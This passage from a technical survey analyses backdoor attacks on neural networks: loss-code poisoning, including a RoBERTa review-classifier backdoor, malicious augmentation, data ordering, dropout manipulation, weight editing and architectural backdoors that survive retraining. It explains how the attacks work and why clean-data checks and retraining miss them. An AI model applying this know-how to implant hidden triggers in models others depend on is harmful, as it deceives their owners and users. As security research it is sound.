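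The attack code can compute both backdoor labels from the correct label alone. For a number $y$ between 0 and 99, the tens digit is $\lfloor y/10 \rfloor$ and the units digit is $y \bmod 10$, so the labels are

$$\nu_{+}(y) = \lfloor y/10 \rfloor + (y \bmod 10), \qquad \nu_{\times}(y) = \lfloor y/10 \rfloor \times (y \bmod 10)$$

The backdoored model gave the right sum on 95.17% of images with the addition trigger and the right product on 95.47% of images with the multiplication trigger. An ordinary model, which outputs the number itself, scores 9.59% and 0.99% because the number equals the sum of its digits for 00 to 09 and equals their product only for 00.

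The success rates are close to the best that could be expected. The model has to read both digits correctly before it can add or multiply them, and it does so on 96.04% of ordinary images. Most failures therefore probably come from misread digits rather than missed triggers.

A fixed-label backdoor only has to detect the trigger and can then ignore the rest of the image, but the model in this experiment needs the rest to answer and also has to tell the two triggers apart. The backdoor is still closely related to the main task because all three behaviours begin with reading the same two digits.

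### From counting faces to naming people

The photographs for the face-identification backdoor came from PIPA, a collection of pictures of 2,356 people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cropped each picture around the tagged faces and fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet18 to count the faces, using 22,424 photographs for training and 2,444 for testing. The trigger was one darkened pixel out of the 50,176 in each picture.

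The model's counting accuracy on photographs without the trigger fell from 87.3% to 86.9%, a difference of about ten test photographs. When the trigger was present, the model recognised the four targeted people 62% of the time. An ordinary counting model scored 4%, because its answers match the attacker's code only by coincidence.

The data were badly suited to this backdoor because more than 22,000 of the training photographs contain none of the four people. A model that always output "none of them" could be right over 98% of the time. To counter this, the attack code divides each photograph's loss by the number of photographs in the batch that share its backdoor label. If only one photograph in a batch of 64 contains a target, it counts as much as the other 63 together. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider 62% high given this imbalance and an architecture not designed to identify faces.

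The backdoor's usefulness for surveillance also depends on how often the model mistakes a stranger for one of the four targets, a rate the paper doesn't report. Suppose 19 photographs in every 1,000 contain a target, which is about the highest share the training data allow. At 62% accuracy on those photographs, the model would correctly identify about 12. If it also mistook 10% of the other photographs for targets, it would produce about 98 false matches, so a person would have to check every match.

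The experiment shows that a model with five harmless-looking outputs can also perform a second task that needs different information from the image. People cannot be identified from the number of faces alone, so the network had to learn features that the main task does not require.

### Reviews that nobody altered

For the "Ed Wood" backdoor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the attack code into a copy of the transformers library and fine-tuned RoBERTa base, a pre-trained language model, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They used 10,000 reviews for training and 5,000 for testing. During training, the attack code replaced a random part of a review with the name of the director Ed Wood and labeled the result positive.

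Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points, or about five test reviews. The backdoored model labelled 98% of reviews containing the name as positive. The ordinary model already labelled 53% of them positive, presumably because about half of all the reviews are positive. If the ordinary model would have labelled the other 2% negative, the backdoor changed the result for about 45 of every 47 reviews that the ordinary model labelled negative, or 96%. This is a fairer measure of the attack than 98%.

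Only a few reviews in the test data mention Ed Wood, so the 98% must come mostly from reviews to which the researchers had added the name. They give two examples of unaltered reviews, both from the IMDb collection. One reviewer complains that "even ed wood could have done a better job", and another calls a director the poor man's Ed Wood. The ordinary model classified both reviews as negative, but the backdoored model classified them as positive.

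These two examples show that unaltered text can activate the backdoor, though they are too few to establish a success rate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that similar backdoors could affect programs that detect abusive comments or screen job applications, where a name could also occur naturally.

### MGDA against simpler methods

MGDA, which recomputes the balance between the tasks during training, makes the attack code longer and slower. To find out whether it is worth this cost, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the two-digit model, which has three losses to balance: reading the number, adding and multiplying. They compared MGDA with a fixed weight of one third on each loss:

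| Method | Reading the number | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed weights | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

MGDA did better on all three tasks. The paper describes its advantage on the main task as at least 3%, but the reported figures give 1.56 percentage points. That is still substantial at this level of accuracy, because it reduces the share of misread numbers from 5.52% to 3.96%. The MGDA model also read numbers slightly better than the model without a backdoor, but this difference of 0.28 points may be chance, because the paper gives a single figure for each method with no margin of error.

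With fixed weights, both backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.28 points, which few people would notice without a good baseline. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report only one set of fixed weights, all equal. That is a reasonable comparison for a blind attacker, but another set might have done better, so the result doesn't settle whether MGDA beats well-chosen fixed weights. The researchers expect MGDA to help most with complex or multiple backdoors. For a simple one, such as labelling everything with a bright pixel as a hen, its advantage could be smaller.

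They also compared MGDA with batch poisoning, in which the code replaces a fixed share of each training batch with triggered examples, as in *BadNets*, and computes one ordinary loss. If the share is $p$, the average loss over the batch is approximately

$$(1-p)\,\ell_m + p\,\ell_{m^*}$$

so choosing the share amounts to choosing a fixed weight. Batch poisoning also leaves fewer ordinary examples in each batch for learning the main task. MGDA outperformed every share they tried, judged by accuracy on the main task and average success on the two backdoors.

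### Time and memory

The attack's most obvious side effect during training is extra computation. An attacked step takes five passes through the model instead of the usual two, so attacking every batch multiplies the number of passes by 2.5. The actual slowdown depends on the hardware and on how long each pass takes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned the film-review model on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, the basic attack increased both training time and memory use.

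The researchers then tried a constrained attack that alters only 10% of the batches and replaces half of the examples in each. This affects about 5% of the training examples, roughly 500 of the 10,000 reviews in each epoch. The constrained attack significantly reduced the overhead. Even if every altered batch still needed all five passes, the total number of passes would rise by only 15%. Clean accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it. The researchers say that attacks on only some training steps can be highly effective, but they don't give an attack success rate for this run.

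A developer can notice the attack from a slow training run only if they know how long the run should take. Hardware and settings also have large effects on training time and memory use. Larger batches shorten training but need more memory, and a batch that is too large crashes the program with or without an attack. Many popular frameworks come with no figures for normal time and memory use across different configurations, so a developer who tries a new model on a new machine has no baseline.

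A company that retrains the same model every day on the same machines could notice the attack more easily, because it could compare training times with earlier runs. It could investigate if training suddenly took twice as long after a library update. But if the malicious code was already there when the company began keeping records, the slower runs would look normal.

### Scale and independent reproduction

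All these results come from one research team and from small models. The experiments ran on two Nvidia TitanX graphics cards. ResNet18 is the smallest network in its original family, RoBERTa base is the smaller of two standard versions, and both are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. None of the experiments involved a model that generates text. A larger model would have more spare capacity for a second task, which might help the attacker, but its training would also be more expensive, so its owner would have more reason to monitor it closely.

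Five of the seven runs fine-tuned an existing model. The other two trained a model from scratch, both with pixel patterns, so the results for single pixels, the toy, face identification and film reviews all depend on starting from a network that had already learned useful features. Fine-tuning is common in practice, so these cases are realistic, but they don't show whether the more ambitious backdoors would also work in models trained from scratch.

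The experiments only partly tested whether the attack could work blind. The code worked without adjusting itself to particular images or reviews, but the same researchers wrote it, chose the datasets and saw the results. A stricter test would have one team write the code and another train a model with it on data the first team had never seen.

Other researchers have reimplemented the attack. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences on images, includes it among the 20 attacks in its software. The main evaluation covers 12 attacks, and the paper gives no separate clean accuracy or attack success rate for the Blind Attack. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a similar software collection, also includes a version but reports no performance figures for any attack. The two reimplementations suggest that other teams could follow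 the method, but neither paper confirms the 99% on ImageNet or any other result in the table above.

Both teams also classify the attack as one in which the attacker controls the training process. That suits a laboratory comparison, where one program runs everything, but such an attacker is much stronger than the one in the original scenario. Wu and colleagues list the trigger as a visible local pattern that is the same for every image, which matches the "hen" backdoor but not the film-review one.

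Other measurements by Wu and colleagues give some indirect support to one premise of the attack, that models learn backdoors easily. On CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned examples usually fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, which fits the success of an attack that starts late in training. The exception was the small patch from *BadNets*, which the network learned more slowly than the main task, although the backdoor eventually worked well. Wu and colleagues think the random cropping and shifting of training images disturbed the patch. The Blind Attack should largely avoid this problem, because its code adds the trigger in the loss computation, after the images have been cropped and shifted.

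## How code poisoning differs from data poisoning

A model backdoored by the Blind Attack can behave exactly like one backdoored by poisoned data. To see where the methods differ, it helps to write a training run as a function:

$$\theta = A(D, \theta_0, r)$$

Here $A$ is the software, $D$ is the stored labeled examples, $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, and $r$ is the random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Data poisoning changes $D$, code poisoning changes $A$, and editing the finished model changes $\theta$ directly.

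Gao and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by how the attacker gets in, and count code poisoning as one of six routes:

- **Data collection:** the victim gathers training examples from sources that an attacker can reach.
- **Code poisoning:** the victim trains with an altered framework or library.
- **Outsourcing:** the victim pays someone else to run the training.
- **Pretrained models:** the victim builds on a downloaded model that already has a backdoor.
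- **Collaborative learning:** many participants train a shared model, and some of them send in malicious updates.
- **Post-deployment:** the attacker changes the weights of a model that is already in use.

A dishonest contractor might also use malicious code, and NIST notes that attackers can insert backdoors through source code, particularly when the victim outsources training. But the contractor is present during training, so they can look at the data, measure accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor, and start again if the backdoor fails. Someone who poisons a library gets one attempt and never learns whether it worked.

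### Access, evidence and reach

| | Data poisoning | Code poisoning | Running the training | Editing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | Some examples or labels | Software the victim will use | The whole training job | The finished model |
| What the attacker must know | The task, and sometimes the likely architecture | The task, the general kind of data and likely architectures | Nothing in advance, since the victim supplies it | The architecture and weights |
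| When the attacker acts | Before training | Before training, though the code runs later | During training | After training |
| What evidence remains | Altered examples in the dataset | Altered software | Records that the contractor holds | Weights that training did not produce |
| Who is exposed | Anyone who trains on those examples | Anyone who trains a suitable model with that software | The contractor's customers | Users of that copy of the model |

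For an investigator, the main difference is the evidence. Poisoned examples stay in the dataset, where someone can find them years later. Code poisoning leaves no clue in the dataset, so the investigator needs the exact version of the software that ran. Gao and colleagues conclude that inspecting stored data before training can help only against attacks on data collection, one of six attack routes. On the other five, the attacker has no reason to show the victim a triggered example before using the trigger.

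The methods also differ in how many training steps they affect. If 1% of the examples in a dataset have the trigger and the program trains in batches of 128, about 28% of batches contain no triggered examples. The basic Blind Attack adds a backdoor loss to every batch while it is active, so every update helps implant the backdoor. The attacker can also limit it to the end of training or to a tenth of the batches. Someone who poisons a dataset can't choose which batches are affected, because the owner's program draws the examples at random.

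Poisoned data can have many victims if the dataset is public. Poisoned code can also reach people who keep their data private and have only a library in common. This is why Gao and colleagues rank code poisoning first for potential victims, though they had very few studies of it. There would be fewer actual victims than downloads, because a user has to train a model with the affected component and the backdoor has to suit the task. An "Ed Wood" backdoor has no use in a road-sign classifier, and label 8 means "hen" in ImageNet but something else in most other datasets.

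Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare data poisoning, trojaning (changing the model itself) and the Blind Attack. All three can produce small triggers that work on any input. In their table, only the Blind Attack is capable of complex behaviour, and only the Blind Attack can work without the attacker altering inputs once the model is in use. The table lists known defences against the other two but none against the Blind Attack.

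These entries describe the attacks researchers had published by then, not the limits of what poisoned data can do. An attacker who can add reviews to a dataset could add some that mention Ed Wood and label them positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite a poisoning attack from the same period whose triggers were features already present in some inputs. *BadNets* also shows that poisoned data can teach a model more than a single fixed answer, since one of its experiments made a model read each digit as the next one up. The lasting difference is whether the attacker needs access to the training data or to the code.

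### Attackers who edit the weights

An attacker who can change the finished model doesn't need to influence training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) manually changed some of the weights in trained image classifiers. They looked for neurons that contributed little to the model's accuracy, adjusted the weights so these neurons responded strongly to the trigger, and connected them to the attacker's label. About 100 sample images were enough to find suitable neurons.

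Across four datasets and four architectures, the edited models assigned the attacker's label to at least 96% of triggered images and lost less than about 3% of their accuracy. Hong and colleagues conclude that poisoning is only one way to backdoor a model.

Gao and colleagues also describe an attack that changes a model's weights while it is running by flipping individual bits in the computer's memory. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, changing 84 of the model's 88 million bits created a backdoor, although the researchers calculated which bits to flip and did not carry out the memory attack itself.

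Someone who can edit a model's weights usually has more direct control over it than someone who can change its training data at will. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) makes this point about any component that others depend on. However, a weight editor has to reach each model separately or compromise a copy that many people download.

### "My data are clean and I trained the model myself"

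An owner might argue: "My data are clean and I trained the model myself, so it has no backdoor." Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The stored examples and their labels are correct.
2. The starting weights were random or came from a model with no backdoor.
3. Nobody else ran the training or changed the weights afterwards.
4. The software trained the model on those examples in the way the owner believes it did.
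5. Correct training on correct examples doesn't produce a backdoor.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Data poisoning breaks premise 1, a backdoored pretrained model breaks premise 2, and a dishonest contractor or someone who edits the weights breaks premise 3. Code poisoning breaks premise 4 and can leave the others intact. The owner's original sentence omits premise 4. The owner ran the training program, but other people wrote most of it, so "I trained the model myself" doesn't cover that premise, though it can easily seem to.

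Premise 1 is also harder to meet than it looks, because it covers labels as well as inputs. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker can't alter any training image, but chooses a feature that some of the images already have and changes the labels of those images. An organisation that takes its own photographs but pays an outside firm to label them could be open to this attack.

Premise 5 holds for backdoors in the sense used here, where the attacker chooses the trigger. A specially designed pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can also make a model with no backdoor misclassify many different inputs. Gao and colleagues compare such patterns to a "ghost" backdoor. But the pattern depends on the model, so an attacker has to work out what it looks like and can't simply decide that it will be a yellow sticker.

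The argument can also discourage people from checking. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that earlier defences were meant for people who distrust their training data or whoever trains their model. An owner who trusts both would see no reason to use them.

### Why retraining brings the backdoor back

Retraining a model from scratch removes a backdoor caused by poisoned data, provided the bad examples have been found and deleted. If the cause was a poisoned loss function, the dataset contains no bad examples to delete, and retraining with the same code implants the same backdoor again. Even if a company replaced all its training photographs, the infected code would add the trigger to the new ones in memory during the next run.

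This works because the synthesizers in the attack code accept any batch the program passes to them. In the ImageNet experiments, the attack worked when training from scratch and when fine-tuning, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare to a daily model update. A company that used infected code for its daily updates would renew the backdoor with each one.

The same problem affects defences that train a second model on clean data for comparison. If the same infected code trains both models, both will have the backdoor, and comparing them may show nothing unusual. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give this as a reason such a defence would fail against their attack.

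The company has to replace the infected software and then train again from random or trusted weights to remove the backdoor reliably. Continuing to train the old model with clean software may not be enough, because backdoors can partly survive retraining, as *BadNets* showed in an experiment with Swedish road signs. A company could also remove a code-based backdoor by accident, without ever discovering the attack, if it switched to another library before its next full training run.

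### Clean files, altered batches

The distinction is harder to apply when malicious code alters the training examples. Augmentation code normally alters examples to help the model cope with variety. *Augmentation Backdoors* presents three attacks that misuse it. In each, the stored dataset is clean and the attacker's code never accesses the model being trained.

The simplest attack uses an ordinary image transformation as the trigger. For a random share of the pictures, the code applies the transformation and changes the label to class 0. The model learns that any picture transformed in this way belongs to class 0. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

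| Transformation used as trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 94.43% | 10.08% |
| Vertical flip | 92.46% | 98.73% |
| 45° rotation | 94.66% | 100% |
| Inverted colours | 94.05% | 98.96% |
| Blur | 94.37% | 100% |
| CutMix with a class 0 picture | 94.43% | 99.34% |
| CutMix with another picture | 94.56% | 99.48% |

CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, was a weaker trigger on MNIST digits, with success rates of 80.78% and 84.16%. Some of these triggers could also occur by accident, since a shaky camera blurs a picture and a tilted one rotates it. An attacker might welcome that, or it might expose the backdoor sooner than they want.

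The researchers suggest checking whether augmentation has changed any labels. This would catch most versions of the attack but works less well for CutMix, which combines the labels of two pictures even without tampering.

The next attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces new images. A normal augmentation GAN takes a picture and returns a different picture of the same class. The malicious one does this for most classes, but when it receives a handwritten 1, it sometimes returns a 0 with the trigger on it. The program still labels the result "1", so the classifier learns to read a triggered 0 as a 1. The paper calls this a clean-label attack because the code never changes a label, but anyone who compared the generated picture with its label could see that they don't match.

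This attack did far more damage to ordinary accuracy. The best MNIST result came from a GAN trained to add the trigger half the time, which gave 99.65% attack success but cut clean accuracy from 99.25% to 83.30%. On Omniglot, a set of characters from many alphabets, the version with 100% attack success cut clean accuracy from 84.14% to 26.21%. Most owners would reject such a model. The ordinary MNIST model in the transformation experiment also scored 99.25%, so the baseline here probably had no GAN augmentation. Some of the loss may therefore come from poor generated images rather than from the backdoor. The attack is notable mainly because the malicious behaviour is in the GAN's weights, so reading the augmentation code would not reveal it.

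The last attack alters AugMix, a method that applies several chains of simple transformations to a picture and blends the results with the original in random proportions. The attacker's code instead chooses proportions that bring the gradient from the blended pictures close to the gradient that a batch of triggered pictures would give. Because the code has no access to the real model, it trains a substitute model alongside it and uses the substitute's gradients. All the labels are correct, no picture contains the trigger, and ordinary AugMix could have produced every picture.

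The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier normally for ten passes over the data and then on only ten maliciously blended batches. Attack success was 84.73% with batches of 32, 89.88% with batches of 64 and 95.77% with batches of 128. Clean accuracy fell by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, from about 84%. The substitute had the same architecture as the real model, which probably helped the attack. The search for the proportions takes noticeable time, and careful reading of the source code could reveal it.

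The first two attacks are arguably a late form of data poisoning, because the model trains on wrongly labelled pictures that contain the trigger. But the owner can't fix the problem by cleaning the dataset, and the same altered software would poison any other suitable dataset. Programs also normally discard each augmented picture after use, and keeping them all as evidence would take a lot of storage. Training on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes, as in the transformation experiment, produces 15 million augmented pictures from 50,000 stored ones.

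### Natural examples chosen for their gradients

The attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) implants backdoors using unaltered training examples, whereas AugMix alters the pictures. The attack code controls only which examples reach the model and when. It could sit in the program that picks random examples, the storage system, the operating system or even the disk.

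The order of training examples affects the result even in honest training. For $N$ batches, let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss on batch $j$ and $H_j$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, both computed at the starting weights $\theta_1$. With learning rate $\eta$, the weights after one pass are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} H_j \, g_k$$

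The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on which batch of each pair came earlier, because every update slightly changes the model that the next batch acts on. The second sum is multiplied by $\eta^2$, so order matters less when the learning rate is small.

Reordering alone can therefore damage a model. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 32, changing the order of the batches lowered test accuracy from 90.51% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the examples into different batches did much more harm. The models' best accuracy was between 26% and 31%, and they reached it during the first pass, while the attack code was still collecting the examples. The effect varies with the setting. On news articles, reordering whole batches made almost no difference. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports only a "modest" loss of accuracy when training began with a short, adversarially chosen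 sequence of unaltered examples.

The backdoor version goes further than reordering. It can repeat some examples and leave others out, so it also changes the first sum in the equation. The code adds the trigger to a batch, computes the gradient this batch would give, and then looks for natural examples with a similar gradient:

$$\min_{X_i} \left\| \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}_j, \theta_k) - \nabla_\theta L(X_i, \theta_k) \right\|^p \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_i \in X$$

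Here $\hat{X}_j$ is the triggered batch, $X_i$ is a candidate batch from the real dataset $X$, and $\theta_k$ is the model at step $k$. The search uses the triggered batch only as a target, and the model never trains on it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the triggered batch has the gradient $(1, -2)$. One natural batch has the gradient $(0.8, -1.6)$ and another has $(-1, 0.5)$. Their squared distances from the target are 0.2 and 10.25, so the code picks the first batch. The optimizer receives only the gradient, so the weights move almost as if the model had trained on triggered pictures.

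Finding the best match is impractical for a real network, which has millions of weights, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random candidate batches and used the closest. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for ten passes and then used a short series of chosen batches. Three to five were usually enough. They tested two triggers: white lines across the top of the picture and a flag-like pattern over the whole picture. In the table, "sees the model" means that the attack code could compute gradients on the real model, and "uses a substitute" means that it trained its own model instead.

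| Trigger and access | Attack success, batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Flag, sees the model | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Flag, uses a substitute | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| White lines, sees the model | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| White lines, uses a substitute | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary poisoned examples | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

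The attack barely affected clean accuracy, but its success varied widely. The white-lines backdoor would be of little use to an attacker. Even with the flag, success depended heavily on the target label, with a standard deviation across labels of 13 to 23 percentage points. Shumailov and colleagues found that the method controls the model's answer when the model is already making a mistake on a picture unlike those it trained on. That may explain why a trigger that covers the whole picture worked better.

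*Augmentation Backdoors* reports that the AugMix attack improved on the best of these results by 5.2%. This is a relative increase, from 91.03% to 95.77%, or 4.74 percentage points. The experiments also used different networks. AugMix still has a clear advantage in principle, because the code can adjust the blending proportions smoothly to improve the match, while data ordering can only use the pictures in the dataset.

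In this attack, the owner's data are clean, including every picture and label that reaches the model. Ordinary training relies on the program picking examples at random, but here it does not. An owner could detect the version of the attack that plants a backdoor by recording how often the program uses each example, since normal training uses each one once per pass. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their training came from.

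### Damage without a trigger

Malicious code can also exploit the randomness in dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. With a dropout rate of $r$, it removes each value with probability $r$ and multiplies the remaining values by $1/(1-r)$. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes a method called DropoutAttack, in which the attacker controls only which values dropout removes.

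Suppose a layer produces the values $(4, 1, 3, 2)$ and the dropout rate is 0.5. Ordinary dropout might randomly remove the second and fourth values and return $(8, 0, 6, 0)$. Malicious dropout could always remove the largest values and return $(0, 2, 0, 4)$. Both remove half the values and double the rest, so both would pass a check of the number of zeros and the scaling.

Always removing the largest values nearly stopped the models from learning, which an owner would notice immediately. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.1% on MNIST, from 82.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, about the level of random guessing.

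Other versions target one class. If the malicious dropout removes all the values that come from pictures of aeroplanes, the model learns almost nothing about aeroplanes. On CIFAR-10, the model recognised none of the aeroplanes in the test set, and its overall accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. On CIFAR-100, where each class is 1% of the data, the model stopped recognising apples, but its overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

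The subtlest version sets aside 10% of the neurons in one layer and trains them only on a few pictures of the target class, so they favour that class whatever the picture shows. On CIFAR-100, the share of apples that the model classified correctly rose from 80.2% to 98.0%, but the share of its "apple" predictions that were correct fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. The test set has 100 apples, so the number of other pictures misclassified as apples rose from about 18 to about 110.

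Overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the normal average of 60.9%. Yuan and colleagues chose the best of five attacked runs for this comparison, reasoning that an attacker could do the same. A dishonest cloud provider could do so, but someone who had only slipped altered dropout code into a library could not.

Access to labels is another obstacle for a library attacker. To target a chosen class, the dropout code needs the pictures' labels, which dropout functions don't normally receive. Yuan and colleagues also tried a version that groups similar pictures and favours whichever class dominates a group. It lowered the precision of the affected class in 11 of 12 single runs on CIFAR-10, but the attacker couldn't choose the class.

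DropoutAttack can still do serious harm. In the researchers' example, a social media company's classifier starts to label inappropriate pictures as "benign". The pictures need no trigger, because the model makes more of these mistakes on all its inputs. For the same reason, DropoutAttack isn't a backdoor. An owner who tests each class separately can find the problem without knowing any secret.

Finding the cause is harder, because poor training data or an ordinary bug could also make one class perform badly. Recording every value that dropout removed would take a lot of resources, and even a complete record might not prove an attack, since unmodified dropout could in principle have removed the same values.

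### A definition that sorts the cases

Published definitions of code poisoning differ in which of these attacks they cover. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models for tabular data, describes code poisoning as changing the training pipeline or data loader to apply the trigger to some inputs. This fits the rotation backdoor but not AugMix or data ordering, where the model never trains on a triggered input. Hong and colleagues describe code poisoning as manipulating the training algorithm so that training on a harmless dataset produces a backdoored model. This definition includes AugMix and data ordering but excludes DropoutAttack, which doesn't produce a backdoor.

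NIST separates what an attacker controls from what the attack achieves. Following the same approach gives three tests:

- An attack is **data poisoning** if correct software, given the altered examples, would produce the harmful model.
- An attack is **code poisoning** if the altered software, given correct examples, would produce the harmful model.
- The result is a **backdoor** if the harmful behaviour appears only on inputs with a trigger that the attacker chose.

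"Software" here means everything between the stored examples and the running model, including the programs that load the data and generate random numbers.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the model trains on | Method | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Stored examples | Triggered examples | Data poisoning | Yes |
| Blind Attack | Loss code | Ordinary examples and triggered copies | Code poisoning | Yes |
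| Transformation or GAN augmentation | Augmentation code or its GAN | Examples altered in memory | Code poisoning | Yes |
| AugMix | Augmentation code | Correctly labelled blends with no trigger | Code poisoning | Yes |
| Data ordering, backdoor version | Software that selects or delivers examples | Unaltered examples, some repeated or missing | Code poisoning | Yes |
| DropoutAttack | Dropout code | Unaltered examples | Code poisoning | No |
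| Handcrafted weights | The finished model | Not applicable | Weight editing | Yes |

The tests also settle some cases that look ambiguous. Gao and colleagues describe poisoned pictures that look harmless at full size but contain a trigger once ordinary software shrinks them for training. This is data poisoning because the stored files are at fault and the software works correctly, even though the trigger appears only while the program runs, as in the augmentation attacks. If a malicious library edited the weights at the end of training, that would be code poisoning, because the library would do the same to a model trained on any clean dataset. An attack that needed both altered examples and altered software would combine the two methods, and the owner could stop it by correcting either one before training.

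## Backdoors inserted by model definitions and compilers

In most of the attacks described so far, training or manual editing puts the backdoor in the model's weights. An attacker who controls the code that defines or compiles a model can instead add operations that detect the trigger and change the output. This kind of backdoor doesn't depend on the weights, because the model doesn't have to learn anything.

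### A path from the image to a late layer

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put such a backdoor into the definition of an image classifier. They started from a small version of AlexNet, a well-known network. Its convolutional layers extract features from the image, a pooling layer shrinks the result to a fixed size, and the last layers turn that into a score for each class. The researchers gave the pooling layer an extra connection from the original image. If $p(x)$ is the layer's normal output and $d(x)$ is the output of a trigger detector, the altered layer returns

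$$h(x) = p(x) + d(x)$$

On ordinary images, $d(x)$ is close to zero and the layer works as usual. When the trigger is present, $d(x)$ is very large, so the last layers receive values unlike any they received in training, and the prediction is wrong.

The detector has to take the original image as input because the attacker doesn't know what weights the convolutional layers will have. No fixed rule can detect the trigger after an image has passed through several layers with unknown weights.

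The first detector responds to a 3 × 3 block of white pixels. Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the detector applies $(e^v - 1)^{10}$ to each value $v$, which gives about 224 for white, 0.013 for light grey (0.5) and 0 for mid-grey (0). It then takes the lowest result in each 3 × 3 region, so a region scores high only if all nine pixels are white. White patches in ordinary photographs can set it off by accident, so the researchers switched to a 3 × 3 checkerboard. The improved detector computes one score for white pixels and another for black pixels in the same region and multiplies them, so the result is large only where the region contains both.

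The backdoor's path has no trainable weights, so training can't change it directly. If the detector often fired during training, the rest of the network might still learn to cancel the backdoor by computing the same function and subtracting it. Training has little to correct when the detector almost never fires on the owner's data.

### Retraining with new weights and new data

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with *BadNets* and with the handcrafted weights of Hong and colleagues. They trained 50 CIFAR-10 models for each attack and kept the best one:

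| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| *BadNets* | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so *BadNets* and the architectural backdoor were equally effective in a model that the victim used as delivered. They differed once the victim trained the model further. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers for German road signs on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass over the data and the *BadNets* backdoor faded slowly, but the architectural one stayed.

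In the strictest test, the attacker trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and checked that each backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. The defender then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each attack. After retraining, the trigger had no more effect on the *BadNets* and handcrafted models than on a model that had never had a backdoor. In the models with architectural backdoors, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. In one example, the model identified every triggered photograph as Will Smith.

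Replacing the weights with random ones erases anything stored in them, so *BadNets* and the handcrafted weights were certain to fail. The architectural backdoor's success is more informative, because it worked with weights, data and a task that the attacker had not chosen. Poisoned loss code also survives a change of data, but it has to train the backdoor into the model again in every run.

### From any wrong answer to a chosen one

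The 2022 backdoor is untargeted, meaning that it causes a wrong answer without controlling which one, so the attacker didn't choose Will Smith. Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that every class score connects to the previous layer in the same way, so before training nothing in the architecture distinguishes one class from another. An attacker who doesn't know the future weights can't predict which class the added values will favour. The backdoor therefore doesn't meet the condition $\theta^*(x^*) = y^*$ given at the start of the report, although it might be enough for someone who only wants a camera not to recognise them. The researchers thought a targeted version would need several triggers or an architecture that treats the classes differently.

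They also tried to automate the design with neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network structures. The backdoors it found were too weak to change many predictions, and training removed them within a few passes. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) used a generator to make a different trigger for each input, partly because a single trigger for all inputs seemed to require a hand-designed detector.

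Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, a paper with four of the same authors, solved both problems. They built detectors from logic gates that need only ordinary arithmetic and have no weights. For inputs $a$ and $b$ that are each 0 or 1, one such gate is

$$\text{NAND}(a, b) = \text{sign}\big((1-a) + (1-b)\big)$$

where the sign of zero is 0 and the sign of a positive number is 1. The gate returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise returns 1. Any logical rule can be written as a combination of NAND gates, so a detector can respond to any pattern the attacker chooses. An automatic search found 1,067 exact ways to build the gate from four basic operations.

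To force a particular class, the altered model changes the scores after the last trainable layer. Suppose the scores for three classes are 2, 5 and 4, and the attacker wants the first class. The code subtracts the highest score from all of them, which gives −3, 0 and −1. This has no effect on the probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between scores. If the detector's output $v$ is 1, the code then raises the target's score $z_t$:

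$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + (1 - \min_j z_j)\, v$$

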